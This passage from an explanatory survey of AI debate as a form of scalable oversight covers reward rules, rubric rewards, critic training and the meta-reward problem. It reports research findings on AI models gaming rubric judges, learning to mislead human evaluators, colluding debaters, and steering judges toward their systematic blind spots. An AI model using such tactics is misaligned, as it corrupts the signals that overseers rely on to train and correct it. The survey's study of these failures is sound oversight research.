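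Kenton and colleagues observed the effect of this incentive under their vote-share rule. Their critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in problems, which sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority. The standard prompt instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but after training it behaved in the same adversarial way as a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the proposer.

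Developers can add penalties to reduce the reward for bad behavior. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and subtracted an amount proportional to the excess from the reward. This penalty lowers the reward for long critiques, whether they are padded or thorough.

A fine for false objections is better targeted, but somebody has to decide which objections are false. In the example, suppose the fine is F and the judge recognises the quibble as false with probability d. Bob expects 0.25 − dF from quibbling and 0 from confirming, so the fine deters him from quibbling if dF is more than 0.25. The judge may also fine him for a real objection, with probability e. Pointing out Alice's double counting earns Bob 0.625 more than confirming her answer, so the fine deters him from pointing it out if eF is more than 0.625. A fine of 1 therefore works if the judge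 catches more than a quarter of the quibbles and wrongly fines fewer than five eighths of the real objections. The second requirement may be harder to meet than it looks, because Alice has an incentive to tell the judge that a real objection is false.

### Paying for correct verdicts

The rule in the last column of the table gives Bob the right incentive in both cases, but applying it requires knowing the correct answer. If developers knew the answer to every training question, they could reward the proposer directly through RLVR and would not need a debate. But they might know enough answers to train a critic or a judge, which they could then use on questions whose answers they don't know.

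Kenton and colleagues tried this with the critic, keeping the proposer fixed and using known answers to reward the critic in one of two ways. In one experiment, they rewarded the critic for correctly stating whether the solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

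Radhakrishnan used the known answers to train the judge instead. The debaters kept their zero-sum reward, while the judge learned to predict the correct answer from their arguments. A proposed follow-up would then freeze the judge and use only its verdicts to train debaters on a new kind of task. This would work only if the judge's skill carried over from the old tasks to the new one.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both debaters can win or lose. In an online discussion, one reader objected that this looked more like an elaborate grader than an adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial case. The researchers replied that they hope to train models under both a zero-sum rule and a mixed one. Under the mixed rule, when the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose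 if they are both wrong; otherwise, neither gains anything.

If each vote is worth +1 or −1 before averaging, the vote counts in the table would earn Bob 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for quibbling over the correct answer and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for pointing out the error in the wrong one. Confirming the correct answer would earn him 0, so he would do better to confirm it than to quibble. The mixed rule removes the reward for quibbling, as long as the judge usually decides correctly.

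This reward scheme is weak when the debaters agree. Without an answer key, "both wrong" can only mean that the judge rejects an answer both debaters support. If the critic agrees with an answer and the judge accepts it, the reward is zero whether the answer is correct or wrong but convincing. The two debaters could therefore avoid any loss by agreeing on answers the judge will accept, which resembles the collusion that led Irving and colleagues to insist on a zero-sum game.

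A zero-sum rule can still reward accuracy if the debaters bet on probabilities. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then says whether an estimate is too high or too low. If Bob says 90% and Alice says this is too high, she gains 0.9 if the claim turns out to be false and loses 0.1 if it is true. When 90% is the right figure, her average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Bob therefore protects himself by giving estimates that Alice cannot improve on, and he has no reason to attack a sound claim. A human judgment settles the bet in the last round. In earlier rounds, the outcome depends on Bob's own estimates for the supporting claims, so nobody needs to know the answer to the original question.

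### A reward only has to rank answers correctly

The theorems about debate set a high standard for the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, require the honest side to win more than half the time. Training the proposer can succeed with a much lower standard, because a model learns from differences in reward. If correct answers to a question earn more reward than wrong ones, training makes the correct answers more likely, even if the judge rejects most of them.

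Suppose correct answers win 30% of the time and wrong answers win 10%. A common training method draws several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If half the answers are correct, the average is 20%. Correct answers score 10 points above that on average, so training favours them. Now suppose the model learns a persuasive style that raises the win rate of wrong answers to 35%. The judge still sides with correct answers 30% of the time, but the group's average rises to 32.5%. Correct answers now fall 2.5 points below it, so training starts to favour wrong answers.

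A judge's accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of how good its rewards are. Suppose a proposer is right 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones gives the right verdict only 36% of the time, yet its rewards push the proposer toward correct answers. If the judge instead accepts 80% of the correct answers and 82% of the wrong ones, it is right 74% of the time, but its rewards push the proposer toward wrong answers.

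For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the *agent score difference*, which compares what a model would earn by arguing for the true answer and for the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the agent score difference, which is the difference between their natural logarithms, is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. A judge that approves every answer has an agent score difference of zero, however accurate its verdicts, because a model gets the same reward for arguing for the false answer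 as for the true one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also model how a difference in reward changes behavior. In their formula, the model argues for the true answer with probability

q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

where a smaller β means that the model responds more strongly to reward. With a difference of 0.29, q is 57% when β is 1 and about 95% when β is 0.1. A small advantage for the truth can thus become a strong preference for it under enough pressure. A small advantage for falsehood grows in the same way.

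Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The ranking argument supports this only up to a point. When correct answers win 30% of the time and wrong ones 10%, training still favours correct answers, so the many rejections of correct answers are tolerable. But if a critic became so good at attacking correct answers that they won only 8% of the time, training would favour wrong answers, as it did when wrong answers won 35% of the time.

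Best-of-N selection shows the importance of ranking most clearly, because it ignores the size of the scores altogether. Arcadia Alignment gives the probability that an answer is selected when n answers are drawn from a pool of N. If k is the answer's rank, with N as the best, and there are no ties, the probability is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from a pool of 50 answers, the top-ranked answer has an 18% chance of being selected, whether the judge scored it 0.9 or 0.2. A critic who lowers every score by the same amount therefore doesn't change any answer's chance of selection. Arcadia Alignment observes that optimising the critic can improve the proposer's accuracy only by changing how the answers are ranked.

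In a real training run, the size of the gap also matters, because rewards are noisy. Suppose a very aggressive critic reduces the acceptance rate to 1% for correct answers and 0.3% for wrong ones. Correct answers are still accepted more often, but with eight independent votes per answer, 92% of the correct answers and 98% of the wrong ones would get no votes to accept. Most groups of answers would tie at zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

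An average win rate can also hide a type of wrong answer that wins often. Suppose nine tenths of the wrong answers win 5% of the time, and the other tenth use a persuasive style that wins 55% of the time. Wrong answers still win only 10% of the time on average, compared with 30% for correct ones. But a wrong answer in the persuasive style is rewarded more often than a correct answer, so training will make that style more common. The average for wrong answers will not reach 30% until half of them use it.

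## Could the quality of an argument be scored directly?

The reward rules described so far depend on the judge's verdict. A developer could instead reward a debater for the quality of its argument. Sound arguments would then receive high rewards and misleading ones low rewards, regardless of the verdict. This would require someone to define what makes an argument good and find a way to measure it.

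### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, merged theories of argument going back to Aristotle into a single taxonomy. According to the survey *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), it is the one that researchers most often adopt. It has three main dimensions:

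- *Cogency* is logical quality. The premises of a cogent argument are acceptable (rationally worthy of belief), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for drawing it.
- *Effectiveness* is rhetorical quality, or success in persuading the target audience. Clarity, emotional appeal and the author's credibility all contribute to it.
- *Reasonableness* is dialectical quality. Reasonable argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and rebuts the objections that its author could have anticipated.

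A debater wins by persuading the judge, so a verdict mostly rewards effectiveness. A direct score could reward cogency and reasonableness instead.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether sodium sinks in water. Alice says it does, because all metals sink in water and sodium is a metal. Her argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But sodium floats, so her first premise is false. Bob says sodium floats because it is silvery. His conclusion is true, but being silvery has nothing to do with floating.

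Bob's premise is irrelevant, so his argument gets a low score for cogency, which is fair to the argument but discourages a correct answer. Alice's premises are relevant and sufficient, so her score depends on whether they are acceptable. Wachsmuth and colleagues use acceptability in place of truth because the truth is often unclear. A judge who has only handled iron, copper and gold could rationally believe that all metals sink. That judge would find only Alice's argument cogent, so she would get the higher reward for a false conclusion.

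Requiring true premises would correct Alice's score, but then somebody has to know whether all metals sink. *InspireDebate* (2025) describes a system for improving AI debaters that scores logic and facts separately. The system translates arguments into formal logic and measures what share of them are valid. Alice's argument would pass that test, so only the factual score could catch her error. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) avoids judging the premises by rewarding arguments that lead a fixed scoring program to classify a claim correctly. This requires training claims that people have already labelled true or false.

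*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), a small legal study, also found that better-rated reasoning did not bring more accurate predictions. GPT-5.4 predicted how the European Court of Human Rights would rule on free-expression cases and explained why, and three law students compared its reasoning with the Court's. When the prompt included an expert's description of the proper steps, the average rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the predictions did not improve. The model was right in 17 of the 22 cases (77%), compared with 18 (82%) without the expert's steps. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. Raina and colleagues consider the reasoning more important than the prediction, because a court's legitimacy depends on its reasons. But rewarding the better-rated reasoning would not have helped a developer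 who wanted correct predictions.

### How well do raters agree?

A developer can score an argument's quality by asking people to rate it, training a model to predict people's ratings, or giving a language model written criteria to apply. The first two methods depend on people agreeing about what they are rating.

Wachsmuth and colleagues began with seven raters and 20 online comments. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was at most 0.22 on any dimension. After discussing the results and refining the guidelines, three raters scored 304 arguments from a debate website. Even for the two who agreed most, α ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. Logical arguments may be more persuasive, or the raters may have had trouble telling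 the two qualities apart, in which case rewarding cogency would partly reward persuasion.

When raters disagree about an argument, the disagreement carries over to scorers trained on their ratings. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) introduced a larger set of rated arguments and trained models on it. It reports that even expert raters strongly disagreed about how effective the arguments were.

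Comparing two arguments is easier than giving one a number, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model can turn many comparisons into scores. It gives each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that argument i beats argument j at

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models repeat 13,952 comparisons that people had made. The best model agreed with the human choices at κ = 0.493, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one person had judged each pair, so we can't tell from the study whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

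In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI judge matched the majority of the human raters 72% of the time. This does not show that the AI judge is better than a person, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's choice. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same problem in ratings of code summaries, where pooling the ratings of people who disagree often makes AI judges appear to equal or surpass them.

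How closely AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the question. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of the 54 AI judges tested agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (κ = 0.80). *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared agreement on several questions about the same set of answers. Agreement between AI judges and people reached 88% of the level among people on how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective questions. This suggests breaking "quality" into narrower questions that are easier to answer.

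### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a checklist of such questions, usually written for one particular prompt. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also include negative weights for things a response should avoid. Developers use rubrics to train models on medical advice, scientific questions and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

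Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 4 to one critical criterion, a warning against combining two drugs, and a weight of 1 to each of six minor criteria. A response that includes the warning and meets one minor criterion scores 5/10, but one that omits the warning and meets all six minor criteria scores 6/10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up criteria, and proposes grouping them so that a response earns credit only if it meets every criterion in a group. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trains models on scientific argument, combines rewards for correctness, coherence and evidence, and multiplies them by a factor that enforces a minimum standard of reasoning.

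Better arithmetic helps only if the judge applies the criteria correctly and the criteria cover what matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a model on medical and science questions. One AI judge applied the rubrics during training, and three stronger models checked its decisions afterwards.

With a weak training judge, the reward rose sharply while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. In a typical error, the weak judge gave full credit when a criterion required two things and the response contained only one. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between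 15% and 21%.

The second problem remained even with the strong judge. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

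Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on its claims being true or on its leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

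In a controlled test, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to an AI judge's scores whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus. A model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus. Models also found a bonus sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. In arguments, confident wording or frequent citations might be such features. A judge can be exploitable even without a planted bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew AI judges' preferences by up to 98%.

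Several groups are working on defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model never trains against the same set for long. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

### Longer rubrics and larger panels

Adding criteria to a rubric that misses important faults may not fix it, because judges may apply each criterion less strictly as the list grows. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges checked the same response against one rule and then against a larger set containing that rule. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that this broke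 a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked 57 rules including that one.

Nearly all such inconsistencies were toward leniency, and they became more common in every model tested as the rule set grew. Training the judge and clarifying the rules reliably helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not. A developer can also check each rule separately, but this takes many more calls to the judge.

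Separate checks still leave the judge to interpret each rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts face the same ambiguity but have appeals to keep interpretations consistent, while AI training has no comparable safeguard. When a judge also gives an overall verdict, the scores on individual criteria may not fully explain it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), judges' scores on a rubric's five criteria left about 55% of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained.

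Another remedy is to use several judges, so that one might catch what another misses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with three language models and Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any reasoning. The judges shared more mistakes than the researchers had expected from such different systems. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending the cases where Jev was uncertain to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, since most of the judges tended to score lower than people did. Shared errors would also limit the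 benefit of using several judges in training, because a model that learned to exploit one judge's mistake would often succeed with the others too.

Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three stronger models rejected it, so their results leave out any mistake that those models shared with the training judge.

### Paying critics for real flaws

A narrower goal is to score only criticism. A critic is useful if it helps a reader find a real flaw, and readers can often confirm a flaw they would not have found on their own. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes a model trained to predict how helpful people would find a critique. The researchers could then judge an answer by generating a critique of it and treating the answer as poor if the critique scored as helpful. They also compared a model's ability to recognise bad answers with its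 ability to put the flaws into words, which matters because a reward for critiques can draw only on what the critic writes.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, rating whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then trained the critic to score well on that model.

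The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could check critiques against it without needing a perfect version of the code. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less, and the critics trained on those comparisons were worse. The method therefore works best for flaws that people know how to insert.

The trained critic caught more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code on their own, and on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But longer critiques, which found more real bugs, also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues handled this by generating 28 critiques for each answer and picking the one with the highest value of

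reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.6 and criticises six. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so the first critique ranks higher. With λ = 0.15, they are 1.3 and 1.5, so the second does. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but a person has to choose λ by deciding how many false alarms to accept for one more real bug. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so a human reader can filter out some of the false alarms.

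### Paying for solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A developer could also reward an argument for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. One model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether they were correct. The prover got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role, and with wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution, so it became harder to fool.

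Unlike a verdict, this reward depends on whether the solution is correct as well as on how convincing it is. In the theoretical version of the game, a helpful prover always earns more for a correct solution that the verifier rejects than for a wrong one that it accepts. Among correct solutions, the more convincing one earns more. This rule requires an answer key, and Kirchner and colleagues left the case without one to later work.

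Training only for correct answers produced solutions that people struggled to check in a limited time. As the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier was involved in training. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model trained this way solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only on correctness. The 2026 paper avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing its answer. A later paper,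 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, questions how much any verifier can guarantee when a person does the checking, noting that people can get even a prescribed check wrong and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question.

### What a checklist cannot list

Direct scores give developers more information than verdicts do. A debater can earn credit for a sound point in a losing case, and a developer can see which criterion an argument failed. Separate ratings for missed and invented flaws also let developers penalise quibbling, which a reward for winning may encourage.

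To score arguments with a rubric, developers must choose the criteria and their weights in advance, and training will push a model towards faults they left out. In a debate, nobody has to foresee every fault, because the opponent only needs to find one in the argument at hand. If Alice says that all metals sink, Bob can reply that sodium is less dense than water, even if no rubric mentions density. The judge still has to recognise that Bob's objection is better than Alice's argument, and a rubric for good debating does not ensure this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, even though both sides of every debate had passed a quality rubric.

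## Does rewarding debaters bring back the problem of specifying the goal?

Debate replaces a reward that nobody can write down with one that depends on a judge's opinion. A sceptic can argue that this only moves the difficulty:

1. For the tasks that debate is meant for, people cannot write down a reward that captures what they want.
2. Debate gets around this by rewarding models for convincing a judge.
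3. Convincing a judge is different from being right.
4. A model trained hard enough will find the cases where the two differ and where convincing pays better.
5. To prevent this, developers need a judge whom only correct answers convince. Specifying such a judge is the original problem again, one level up.

The *meta-reward problem* is the question of how to reward debaters for arguing well, and whether a rule for doing so is as hard to specify as the original goal. The sceptic thinks it is just as hard.

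The argument may also lead to a regress. If developers worry that debaters are fooling the judge, they can appoint somebody to check the verdicts. But the checker needs a standard for good judging, and somebody has to justify that standard. Kovařík and Carey consider holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly in the first, and warn that the second debate may be harder to judge than the original question.

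Supporters of debate accept part of this objection. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions under which debate would solve *outer alignment*, roughly another name for the specification problem. Supporters and critics disagree about how good that input has to be and whether getting it is easier than writing the reward.

### Testing the premises

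For some tasks, people can write the goal down. Kovařík and Carey note that anyone can tell who won a game of Go or solved a system of equations, so the most convincing answer in such a debate is also the most accurate. But when the question is which restaurant to visit or which of two immigration policies is better for society, a misleading argument may win. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls tasks "fuzzy" when they have no clear criteria and people make systematic errors in judging them. Even tasks with clear criteria have fuzzy parts. Kenton and colleagues note that a coding agent should write code that passes its tests and is also maintainable.

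Debate is designed to reward the debater who convinces the judge, and instructions to the judge change this only a little. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish a debater for any behaviour that the opponent reveals as misleading, even if the original question then goes unanswered. This discourages only the tricks that the judge will recognise.

Two large experiments show that training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the models no better at the tasks. Although the researchers had not set out to produce a misleading model,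 the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18.3 for programming.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

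In both experiments the models had no opponent, so the results are stronger evidence against consultancy than against debate. Liu and colleagues' study, which found an 8.6-point shift towards the side using rhetorical tricks, came closer to testing debate. In it, 369 people each read a debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

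This study probably overstates how well such tricks would work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged after adding the tactic, so no opponent pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. However, the tactics came from a prompt, and a model trained against the same kind of judge might find better ones.

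### When winning and truth coincide

A convincing answer can be wrong even when the judge has no bias and the debaters never lie. Kovařík and Carey show this with a mathematical model called *feature debate*.

The world in this model is a long list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them, such as how likely a claim is to be true. Each debater states an answer, and the two then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each. The judge begins with accurate background knowledge and updates correctly on every fact. The first debater's reward is

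u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

where f̂ is the judge's final estimate and a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. The second debater receives the negative of this, so each debater gains by being closer than the other to the judge's estimate. The judge has two weaknesses. It has time for only 2N facts, and it treats them as if nobody had selected them.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, an honest debater can reveal all of them alone in N turns, so the true answer wins. With one more feature, the answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if four keys all fit their locks, and the judge knows that a key fits about one time in a hundred. All four do fit, but each debater has three turns. Alice shows that three keys fit, while Bob reveals irrelevant facts. The judge still gives the last key a 1% chance of fitting, so the final estimate for this true claim is 1%. Debaters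 who play to win will therefore both answer "1%" from the start.

Another kind of question keeps the judge undecided. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of four switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until the judge has seen all four. Neither debater can reveal all four in three turns, and either can refuse to help, so the best strategy is to answer "50%", although the truth is either 0% or 100%. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each switch revealed to be on moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, which gives the last speaker a large advantage.

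Developers can measure that advantage without knowing the right answer. If reversing the speaking order changes the judge's estimate by δ, optimal play can produce an answer that is wrong by at least δ/2. A small advantage is less informative because the error can still be large. In the example with the four keys, the speaking order makes no difference, but the answer is wrong by 0.99.

Debate does better when the evidence consists of independent points for and against a claim. Each point then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, and each debater does best by using its strongest points. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, the points for a claim have strengths 2, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the points against it have strengths 2.5 and 1.5. Together they favour the claim by 5.5 − 4 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. The judge's estimate depends on how long the debate lasts:

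| Turns for each side | Total for | Total against | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 38% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 62% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 82% |

A short debate favours the side whose case rests on a few strong points. Kovařík and Carey also show that a short debate can be accurate if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. In their version of the debate, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and 16 turns per debater are enough to reduce the error to a sixteenth of the largest difference the features could make.

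The model may make debate look worse than it is, in two ways. First, its judge is not suspicious enough to realise that Bob would have shown the fourth key if it didn't fit. Second, its debaters can only reveal facts, whereas real debaters can make broad claims for an opponent to attack. If Alice could say "all four keys fit" and Bob had to name one that did not, the judge would need to try only one key. The switches could be handled by the same halving method as the sum of 1,024 numbers. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate.

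Broad claims help less against distractions. In the model, a dishonest debater can reveal an apparent problem that has a solution. The honest debater may need several turns to show the solution, and the judge may run out of patience before then.

### Is the judge's task easier than the original one?

Supporters can reply that the judge in a debate only has to decide whether a passport will arrive in time, and never has to define a good holiday. So the sceptic is wrong to demand a judge who is right about everything people care about.

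This reply works only if the answer to the small question settles the large one. Irving and colleagues describe a debate in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Alice should then win, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point. They suggest having debaters state their confidence in every point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. The judge would then have to weigh probabilities, which people often find difficult.

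Supporters can also reply that the sceptic's argument leaves out the opponent. A lie that convinces people when nobody answers it may fail if an opponent is rewarded for exposing it. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests this in a successor to the 2018 experiment with digits. The agents are *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of their options. Shrinking that fraction makes an agent optimise harder for the judge's approval. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate.

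That result supports the reply, but it is weaker than the theory of debate would suggest. Debate did barely better than combining the same judge's opinions over random selections of pixels. The opponent seems to have prevented the harm that optimisation did in consultancy, but to have shown the judge little that random evidence would have missed. When the judge was also trained, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

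An opponent also doesn't help if the judge fails to recognise a refutation. Kovařík and Carey mention the extreme case of a debater who bribes or threatens the judge. This can work even if the debater can't carry out the promise or threat, as long as the judge believes it.

Another reply is that training only needs the judge to rank answers correctly, as in the earlier example where correct answers won just 30% of debates. This is a much lower standard, but the ranking has to hold for every kind of answer the model might learn to give, including kinds that did not exist when developers tested the judge.

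Finally, the regress can stop at questions with known answers. Developers can test a judge on these, then retrain or replace it if it does badly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends that, before using debate on a new type of task, developers check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's points or accepts them without checking.

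Some tests of a judge don't need an answer key. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges changed their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The rate was 32% for a small model and 12% to 15% for a family of stronger ones. Across eight judges, those that changed their verdicts less often were also more accurate. But a judge can pass this test and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake in both orders.

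Passing a test with known answers shows that a judge is reliable on questions like those in the test. For questions that nobody can check, developers have to predict how well the results will carry over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar point about training on easier tasks. The debaters also keep learning after the test, so the judge will face arguments that were not in it.

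### Random errors and consistent errors

A judge's mistakes matter more if they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, at random. If the judge could hear the same debate 15 times with no memory of the earlier hearings, the majority verdict would be right 95% of the time. Training averages over many debates in a similar way. A lie that wins once by luck will lose most of its later debates, so the model will learn to avoid it.

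Now suppose the judge is always wrong about the same 30% of questions. Repeating a hearing 15 times gives the same verdict each time, so accuracy stays at 70%. Training can make this worse, because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. Suppose a dispute could end on any of 100 small questions, three of which the judge gets wrong. A dishonest debater who picked among them at random would end on one of those three in 3% of debates. Training rewards the debater each time this happens, so it can learn to steer every debate towards those three questions unless its opponent steers it away.

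*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) makes this argument about the "cognitive blind spots" of human judges. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) also addresses it and calls for solutions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that a judge should be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just on average.

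*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists many possible sources of such errors, including prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on an earlier post from the institute, wrote that some causes of error produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can push a judge in a predictable direction. Dearnaley proposes that AI systems study these patterns and correct for them, but that requires systems that already have the goal of doing the research well.

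### Letting the opponent correct the judge

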